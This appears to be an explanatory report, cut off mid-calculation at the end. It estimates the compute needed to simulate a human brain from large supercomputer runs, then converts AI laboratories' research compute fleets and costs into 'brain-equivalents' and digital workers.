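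## Running brain simulations on supercomputers

Neuroscientists have already run networks with as many neurons as the human brain, which gives practical evidence of how much computing it takes to imitate the brain's cells rather than match its abilities. On the hardware used for one such run, simulating a brain takes roughly 90,000 times the central figure of 10^15 operations per second. Most of that requirement comes from moving data between and within chips.

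Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer.

### What an emulation would need

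The simplest neuron model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up incoming signals as a voltage that slowly leaks away, and it fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating it takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and dividing the cell into compartments multiplies that number. The most detailed models simulate individual atoms for a few microseconds at most, so they are more useful for improving the simpler models than for simulating a brain.

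The report estimates the requirements of two versions of a brain simulation. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other is moderately detailed, with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. Neither version includes long-term learning, so neither could form new memories.

A worm with 300 neurons or a fruit fly with 140,000 would fit on one modern GPU. A moderately detailed mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a human brain one close in capability to Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when it opened. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives more specific figures. Schons led the emulation report, but its own estimate of the arithmetic per neuron leads to much lower totals:

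| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Operations per second, from Schons | 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 | About 10^19 |
| Operations per second, at the report's 0.3 to 4 million per neuron | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| GPUs, with the simplest neurons | 20 | 20,000 |

The gap probably comes from the synapses, which an ordinary program updates about every 0.1 milliseconds. Event-driven programs update a synapse only when there is a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, which is about the size of the gap. Event-driven updating helps less when many neurons are firing, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to it because their voltages change continuously.

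Simulating a brain takes 10 to 30 times as much memory as storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, because the simulation has to store several changing quantities for each synapse. On Schons's figure of 10^19, Colossus 2 could do enough 16-bit arithmetic for about 44 human brains at 30 per cent utilisation. On the central figure, it could do enough 8-bit arithmetic for 880,000.

### The largest runs

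In 2014, simulating about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons filled the main memory of Japan's K computer, according to JARA's *Ready for Exascale*. Lu, Du and colleagues later ran a human-scale network at Fudan University (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran one with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen (*CerebroSim*, 2026). Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku in 2025. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues used two smaller machines to test software meant for Europe's JUPITER supercomputer (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025).

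| Network | Machine | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Fudan's GPU cluster | Integrate-and-fire | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Human brain | LineShine | Integrate-and-fire | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 36,864 processors |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | Biophysical | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| Visual areas of a macaque's cortex | JUSUF | Single-point neurons | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 V100 GPUs |
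| Random network | Leonardo | Single-point neurons | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 A100 GPUs |

The Fudan network ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. More firing means more messages between GPUs, and Schons blames the slowdown mainly on GPUs waiting for these messages. Lu and colleagues had already cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half by choosing which neurons to put on each GPU.

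Memory also limited the network. Each GPU had only 16 gigabytes, less than five bytes for each synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan software doesn't store synapses individually. The network had about 550 synapses per neuron, while real neurons have thousands. The actual number may be even lower, because the average numbers of inputs Lu and colleagues give for each part of the brain add up to 24 trillion synapses, half the total they report. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same simulator, gives a figure of 1,000 trillion synapses for a real brain.

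LineShine had a similar problem with messages, which averaged 357 bytes, while the machine's links need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages travelling in the same direction. They also used the time a spike takes to cross a real brain to send messages before they were due, whenever the network had room. This made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as standard methods did, but it still sustained only 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used.

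Their software can save memory by not storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program recreates its connections from a random seed, so the same neuron always gets the same ones. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent. This method works only because the wiring is random and never changes, so it could not recreate a particular person's connections or ones that had changed through learning. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,700 terabytes of memory. That is within Schons's range for a human brain.

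Feng and colleagues report that the calculations took about 48 minutes but not how much brain activity they covered, so the slowdown is unknown.

The mouse simulation on Fugaku has far fewer neurons because it models each one in much more detail. It reached an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second, about 2 per cent of the 4 × 10^17 that Carlsmith gives as the whole machine's peak. It uses a communication method that Feng and colleagues criticise because every process receives all the spikes and has to filter out those it doesn't need.

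No run on JUPITER has yet matched the human cortex. Futurism reported in January 2026 that researchers had shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run there, but those numbers are a projection. Golosio and colleagues ran networks on up to 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. To check whether larger networks would fit in memory, they had four GPUs each build their share of the network without running it. JUPITER has 24,000 GH200 chips, according to NVIDIA, so the projection is plausible. But their paper describes 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex. By that count the cortex would have about 350 trillion connections, and the projected network would have less than a third of them.

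The researchers' models based on anatomy are much smaller. One model of a human hemisphere has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*.

### The implied cost of one simulated brain

If a machine takes 15 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, a machine 15 times as fast should keep up with real time, provided the program scales perfectly. Multiplying a machine's peak speed by its slowdown therefore gives an estimate of the computing speed needed to run the simulation in real time.

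The Fudan run covered a whole brain. If each of its GPUs was about as fast as a V100 (10^14 FLOP/s), then at the lowest firing rate:

> implied cost = 14,012 × 10^14 × 65 = 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The macaque simulation provides a check, because it did use V100s. It ran 15 times slower than real time:

> macaque visual areas = 32 × 10^14 × 15 = 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s
>
> scaled up to 47.8 trillion synapses = 4.8 × 10^16 × 1,975 = 9.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s

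The results from two different programs on very different machines suggest that simulating a brain takes around 10^20 FLOP/s, about 90,000 times the central figure, although their close match is partly luck. If so, the 3.1 million H100e that the five largest developers may use for research, running at their 16-bit peak, could simulate about 34 brains, compared with 1.8 million on the central figure.

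A better program could probably run the same network with far less computation. Simulating scattered spikes can't make use of the V100's matrix circuits, and the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed is about 1.5 × 10^13 operations per second. Using that speed in the estimate would lower the Fudan run's implied computing requirement to 1.4 × 10^19.

The model's equations need much less arithmetic than even that. The Fudan program updated its neurons every millisecond, and an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4,000 to 40,000 operations per second. If each spike takes 1 to 10 operations at a synapse:

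> neurons = 8.6 × 10^10 × (4,000 to 40,000) = 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15
>
> synapses = 4.78 × 10^13 × 7 spikes × (1 to 10) = 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15
>
> total = about 7 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^15 operations per second

By this count, more than 99.9 per cent of the implied computing requirement comes from waiting, memory access and circuits the program can't use. The arithmetic total is close to the central figure of 10^15, but this is weak support for that figure because Carlsmith counted spikes and neuron updates in much the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 for a spiking network falls between the arithmetic total and the implied requirement.

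Different hardware can remove some of the waste. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time on Graphcore's processors, which keep data in memory on the chip. Nobody has shown that this speed is possible in a network of billions of neurons, where most of the delay comes from messages between chips. Neuroscientists would like to run simulations a hundred times faster than real time, partly because learning takes so long.

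The implied computing requirement is an upper estimate only for networks as simple as these. Lu and colleagues left out the delay before a spike arrives, many kinds of receptors and ion channels, and all changes to synapses through learning. Including these could require much more computing. Even if the mouse simulation had run in real time, Fugaku's peak speed would imply about 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per detailed neuron, about 40 times the figure per neuron in the Fudan run.

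### Why the cost says little about intelligence

None of the human-scale networks can do what a person does. Lu and colleagues based their wiring on MRI scans of one of the authors. The scans showed roughly which small regions connect to each other, but not the direction of the connections or which neurons they join. The program filled in the rest at random, following statistical rules.

The researchers then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the model's activity resembled the author's brain scans. The correlation between the two reached 0.93 for the brain at rest. This is weak evidence about the value of simulating 86 billion neurons, because they did the fitting on a network of 200 million neurons with about 100 synapses each.

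The researchers also tested the model on a visual task, in which the author looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. They worked out an input signal from scans of the author's visual cortex, rather than from the pictures themselves, fed it into the matching part of the model and let the activity spread. A separate statistical formula, fitted to the author's real scans and ratings, turned the resulting activity into a score. The scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the author's ratings over 30 trials. The model's activity therefore carried some information about the pictures, but the formula was what turned it into a rating.

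A much smaller model has come closer to producing behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated a fruit fly's brain using the real wiring diagram of its roughly 140,000 neurons. When the researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, activity spread through the network much as it does in living flies, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. Most of the virtual brain was silent, as Schons points out, and it could not fly, learn or court a mate. But because it used a real wiring diagram, it got further than the human-scale networks, and it needed hardware no more powerful than a gaming computer.

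Biologists mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* long ago, and a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But simulations can still reproduce only some of the worm's behaviours, because the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes at a time, and researchers can't tell how to set the model's parameters.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides brain emulation into scanning a brain's connections and their strengths, and learning the rules by which its neurons compute and change. An emulation needs both, but the human-scale networks simulated on supercomputers have random connections and greatly simplified rules. A faster computer would therefore run them in less time without making them any more intelligent.

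## OpenAI and its rivals: how much of a laboratory's computing goes to research

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for research. At 30 per cent utilisation and 10^15 operations per second per brain, that half provides the computing of about 500,000 brains. Epoch AI worked out the fleet's size from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, and the research share from reports about OpenAI's spending.

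### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years in gigawatts. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interprets these figures as the peak power draw of the computing equipment alone, but allows a 10 per cent chance that they include cooling and the rest of the building. If they do, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

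Converting power into computing requires knowing which chips OpenAI uses. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia had recently sold. By the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 chips of the Hopper generation for each of the newer Blackwell chips. A chip's share of its server's power, plus about 14 per cent for other computing equipment, gives the power needed for each:

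> H100 = 1,275 watts × 1.14 = 1,453 watts, for 1 H100e
>
> GB200 = 1,833 watts × 1.14 = 2,090 watts, for 2.53 H100e
>
> mixture = (1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts = about 945 H100e per megawatt
>
> 1,950 megawatts × 945 = 1.84 million H100e

The power figure here is slightly above 1,900 megawatts because Epoch AI allows for errors in OpenAI's own total. The full model also includes the old A100 chips that made up much of the 2023 fleet. These do far less computing per watt, which helps explain why the median is lower, at 1.74 million. The 90 per cent interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

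| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100e | Brains (10^15, 30 per cent utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 61,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 230,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1 million |

Computing grew 17-fold in two years while power grew about ninefold, because the newer chips do more computing per watt. The least certain part of this estimate is the assumed mix of chips. If cloud companies gave OpenAI their newest chips first, it had more computing than estimated here.

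Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it was running at about $24 billion a year by December 2025, or $2.8 million an hour. This method gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour per H100e.

The two methods agree well for 2025, with medians 6 per cent apart, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more, because the spending method relies on guesses about both the price and how fast spending rose within each year.

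Neither figure is meant to cover the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25 per cent. Leaving them out makes sense in a count of research computing, because OpenAI probably can't use them for its own experiments.

### The five fleets

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers with the most computing.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 per cent interval for 2025 | Brains, end of 2025 |
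|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 940,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 710,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 590,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 380,000 |

(When Epoch AI announced the data in September 2026, it gave 615,000 for SpaceXAI, a difference too small to matter here.) The five fleets together grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled.

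SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain, because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites and SpaceX has published details of both. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. For each, the top of the interval is at least two and a half times the bottom, because their parent companies own the chips and don't disclose how those chips are divided.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud. But the cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, and the other half includes search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half was DeepMind's:

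> DeepMind's share = 50 per cent × 35 per cent + 50 per cent × 57 per cent = 46 per cent
>
> 3.42 million H100e × 46 per cent = about 1.58 million H100e

The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40 per cent of Google's computing. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training would then use most of the half that doesn't go to Google's cloud business.

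Meta also uses large neural networks to choose the posts and advertisements on its social networks. Analysts thought in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60 per cent of its graphics chips. Early that year Meta had said most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but it then spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers and promised them a great deal of computing. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the AI laboratory's share of Meta's computing is 33 to 80 per cent.

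The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate could be biased, but Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centres makes it believable. Project Rainier alone had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with about 200,000, as well as Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

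Reports of Anthropic's spending seemed to point to a smaller fleet than the memo did. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's chips might be cheaper, or that much of its growth might have come late in the year.

Anthropic's share prospectus, published after that estimate, supports the second explanation. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $2.33 billion of that in the first half, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It therefore spent $5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much, so a full-year total understates the computing capacity Anthropic had in December.

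### The research share

Investors' documents from September 2024 allow a rough breakdown of OpenAI's computing that year. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so that OpenAI actually incurred $2 billion of research costs in 2024:

> research and training = $3 billion + $2 billion = $5 billion
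>
> share of all computing = $5 billion ÷ $6.8 billion = 74 per cent

That adjustment makes little difference, since the share would be 69 per cent without it. The documents also relied on projections for the last three months of the year.

In 2025 research's share fell to about half, or $8 billion. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled that year, according to a report by The Information cited in StartupCafe's *OpenAI estimează cheltuieli de 600 miliarde dolari pentru capacitate de calcul*. Those costs were $1.8 billion in 2024, so they would have been $7.2 billion in 2025, which roughly fits an even split.

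OpenAI's research computing grew quickly even as its share of the company's total fell. If each year's research share applied to the chips OpenAI had that December, about 280,000 H100e went to research at the end of 2024 and about 870,000 a year later, roughly three times as many.

At Anthropic the share has moved the other way, judging by figures from the prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimated the last two lines of spending:

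| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at least | 52 per cent | 66 per cent |

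"Internal use" means Anthropic's staff running Claude. Much of that probably counts as research too, since Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the two periods, but serving customers cost only 2.3 times as much, which left room for research to grow. Customers also wanted the computing that went to research. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it had, so it was turning some of them away or rationing them while it spent two-thirds of its budget on things other than serving them.

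These figures allow a better estimate than the roughly 3.1 million H100e for research that comes from applying OpenAI's half to all five developers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that research and training accounted for $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion Anthropic was thought to have spent on computing in 2025. Applying that 60 per cent share to Anthropic's December fleet gives about 710,000 H100e.

DeepMind may have had about a million H100e for research. This estimate is based on a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. Google's own chips probably cost it less than $1 an hour per H100e, so half of that money would pay for about a million H100e for a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the accounts don't separate computing from salaries.

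If Meta and SpaceXAI used half of their fleets for research, adding OpenAI's 870,000 brings the total to 3.4 million H100e, or about 2 million brains at the central figure. That is only a tenth more than the simpler estimate, and the guess about DeepMind could easily be wrong by more than the difference.

### Experiments and final runs

Very little of this computing trains the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research budgets with the cost of their final training runs, the ones that produced a released model:

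| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They didn't disclose the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu estimated it:

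> cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s at 25 per cent of their 16-bit peak takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour.

OpenAI's share for final training runs depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 an hour for each H100, the midpoints of those ranges give a cost of roughly $430 million, out of about $500 million for all the final runs of that period. MiniMax's share is also sensitive to one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower the share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total would still include their experiments.

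The rest of the money pays for testing ideas at small and medium scale, generating training data, basic research, and training models that are never released. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on these as on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed that research used a third as much computing as training.

A company trying to catch up should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' output. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders and its share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

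The shares also measure money rather than arithmetic, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final training run. Engineers prepare a final run for months and then keep tens of thousands of chips busy with that one job. With experiments, chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail, and researchers hold on to machines while they look for a bug. A small experiment may also be too small to justify the effort of tuning its code.

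Some kinds of research use chips inefficiently even when nothing goes wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Its chips spend much of their time generating text, and the speed of their memory limits how fast they can do so. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20 per cent in their article but 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix, a discrepancy that suggests outsiders know little about the true figure.

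### OpenAI's research fleet in brains

The conversion for the end of 2025 takes two steps:

> 1.74 million H100e × 50 per cent = 870,000 H100e
>
> 870,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 30 per cent = 5.2 × 10^20 operations per second

That is about 500,000 brains at the central figure of 10^15, 50 million at 10^13 and 5,000 at 10^17. Uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet changes the result far less, since Epoch AI's interval is about 370,000 to 650,000 brains at the central figure.

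Utilisation of 30 per cent is probably too high for research, since even Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 reached only about 20 per cent of 8-bit peak speed in training. If final training runs use a tenth of the research chips at 20 per cent utilisation, and other research uses the rest at 10 per cent, the average is 11 per cent. OpenAI's research chips would then provide as much computing as about 190,000 brains.

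Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If that continues, more of the chips used for research will be running AI agents, which usually takes up a smaller share of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does.

### What a brain-hour costs

An H100e at 30 per cent utilisation is worth 0.59 of a brain, so the price of a brain-hour is the hourly price of an H100e divided by 0.59. Prices vary a good deal with the date and the contract:

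| Basis | Price of an H100e for an hour | Price of a brain for an hour (10^15) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cost for its own chips | Less than $1 | Less than $1.70 |
| Three-year rentals, August 2025 | $1.30 to $1.60 | $2.20 to $2.70 |
| SpaceX's contract with Google, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $7.60 |
| SpaceX's first contract with Anthropic, May 2026 | About $5.70 | About $9.60 |

The two SpaceX prices come from dividing monthly payments by estimated capacity. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells and counts as about 280,000 H100e:

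> $920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) = $4.50 per H100e-hour

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The price per H100e in the last line of the table is based on an assumed total of 300,000 H100e, and would be lower if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 were larger than this total implies.

Both contracts cost about three to four times as much as the 2025 rentals. Part of the difference is a general rise in prices, which Epoch AI put at about 30 per cent by May 2026. The rest may be a premium for chips that were already running. Anthropic told investors that it buys short-term computing when demand exceeds what it ordered in advance, and that this usually costs more.

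At Google's contract price, running the computing equivalent of one brain continuously for a year costs about $66,000 at the central figure, $660 at the low figure of 10^13, and $6.6 million at the high figure of 10^17. At 11 per cent utilisation, the cost at the central figure would be about $21 an hour, or $180,000 a year.

### Fleets and contracts in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple because newer chips do more for each dollar. Growth of three to four times would give OpenAI 5 to 7 million H100e by the end of the year. If half of that capacity still went to research, the research half would equal 1.6 to 2.1 million brains, close to what all five developers had for research a year earlier. Higher rents for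 computing could reduce the total, although OpenAI's long contracts protect it from some of the increase.

Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, that would be about 4.5 to 5.5 million H100e each.

Announced gigawatt figures are usually much larger than this because they are for contracted capacity. By the spring, OpenAI had passed its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, originally set for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But it had signed for 3 of those 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, and chips that are still on order can't be used for experiments.

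OpenAI has signed more contracts since. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a single lease as large as the whole earlier goal. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reported that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to provide 457 megawatts of AMD's chips over six years. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the TensorWave deal would provide about 400,000 H100e, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024.

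OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and that it expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, contrasted these plans with reports that developers were delaying or cancelling about half of the data centres due to open in the United States.

Anthropic is known to have added about 200,000 H100e at Project Rainier and about 300,000 at Colossus in the first half of 2026. These additions would have raised its total from 1.2 million H100e to at least 1.7 million by mid-year. Its spending suggests that two-thirds of this went to training, research and internal use. That would be about 1.1 million H100e, or the equivalent of 670,000 human brains.

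The Colossus deal has since grown much larger. Its original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, were $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity in December, according to Tom's Hardware. At the prices in the two SpaceX contracts above, that would rent 740,000 to 940,000 H100e.

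If so, Anthropic's share is about half of the 1.75 million H100e that the two Colossus sites had in November. Subtracting Google's 280,000 as well would leave SpaceXAI with roughly 530,000 to 730,000, about as much as it had at the end of 2025, even though the sites have tripled in size. SpaceX could take the chips back fairly quickly, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

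Anthropic's other large contracts start later and last longer. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, most of which it expected from 2027. Its prospectus lists $161 billion in rent for TPUs from Broadcom, and payments of at least $114.5 billion to Google and at least $110 billion to Amazon. Mint reports a total of $900.9 billion in long-term commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030.

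Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. At $2 an hour each, that would pay for about 6 million H100e. Later chips will probably be cheaper for the same speed, so the same money may buy more computing. But Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at only $46 billion a year, so it can't keep all these contracts unless its sales continue to grow quickly.

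### Computing per researcher

Anthropic's prospectus also makes it possible to estimate computing per employee. The company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Its revenue per employee over those twelve months was $6.6 million, so:

> employees = $35 billion ÷ $6.6 million = about 5,300
>
> research computing per employee = 1.1 million H100e ÷ 5,300 = about 210 H100e

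That is about 125 brains for every employee, including those in sales or law. If a third of the staff did research, each researcher had about 630 H100e, or 380 brains. Anthropic spent more than $1.1 million per employee on research computing in six months.

OpenAI's computing per researcher depends on how many researchers share its 870,000 H100e. With 1,000 researchers, each would have about 520 brains' worth of computing, and with 3,000, about 170. Mark Zuckerberg has promised Meta's laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but he gave no number, and the promise may not cover the largest training runs.

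Smaller companies also spend more on research computing than on staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. MiniMax's $142 million would rent about 8,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. That is equivalent to 4,800 brains, or a hundredth of OpenAI's research fleet.

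A university group of five people sharing one server with eight H100s has 4.7 brains' worth of computing, or about one brain per person. A $100,000 grant would rent slightly less, about six H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Each member of such a group has less than a hundredth of the computing available to the average Anthropic employee.

The difference matters most for large experiments. If every H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, the eight-chip server would take about 200 years to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's research fleet could do the same in about 17 hours, if one job could use all of it.

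The university group has several billion times the computing of a typical AI program from the 1-MIPS decades. Its members can train small models and study the inner workings of larger ones that companies have released. They can't test whether an idea still works at the size of a leading laboratory's models, and much of a laboratory's research budget goes to such tests.

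## Counting by work done: Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 equal about 500,000 brains, whatever models the chips run. Counting by work done usually gives a much larger number for the same chips, and that number grows as models improve, even without more chips.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how many people it would take to match the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, on the tasks it could already do. Their median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

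### From chips to tokens to workers

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in autumn 2025 and used 44 per cent of them for inference. It assumed utilisation of 5 to 30 per cent, with 4-bit arithmetic on the chips that support it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so Epoch AI guessed that 50 to 300 billion parameters take part in producing each token, at two operations each:

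> 1.1 million H100e × 44 per cent = about 480,000 H100e, or roughly 10^25 operations a day
>
> operations per token = 2 × (50 to 300 billion) = 100 to 600 billion
>
> tokens per day = 10^25 ÷ (100 to 600 billion) = 17 to 100 trillion

Epoch AI made a second estimate from usage figures. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and would have reached 4 billion by September if the previous year's trend had continued. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for customers who use the model through their own software, GPT-5 would have produced 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month across its models that July, or about 32 trillion a day, so Epoch AI's figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

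The harder step is deciding how many tokens make a person's working day. Epoch AI tried two answers. One treats thinking as silent speech at 380 words a minute:

> 380 words a minute for eight hours = about 240,000 tokens
>
> 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

The other uses tests by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then sets AI models the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour:

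> eight hours of such tasks = 0.8 to 8 million tokens
>
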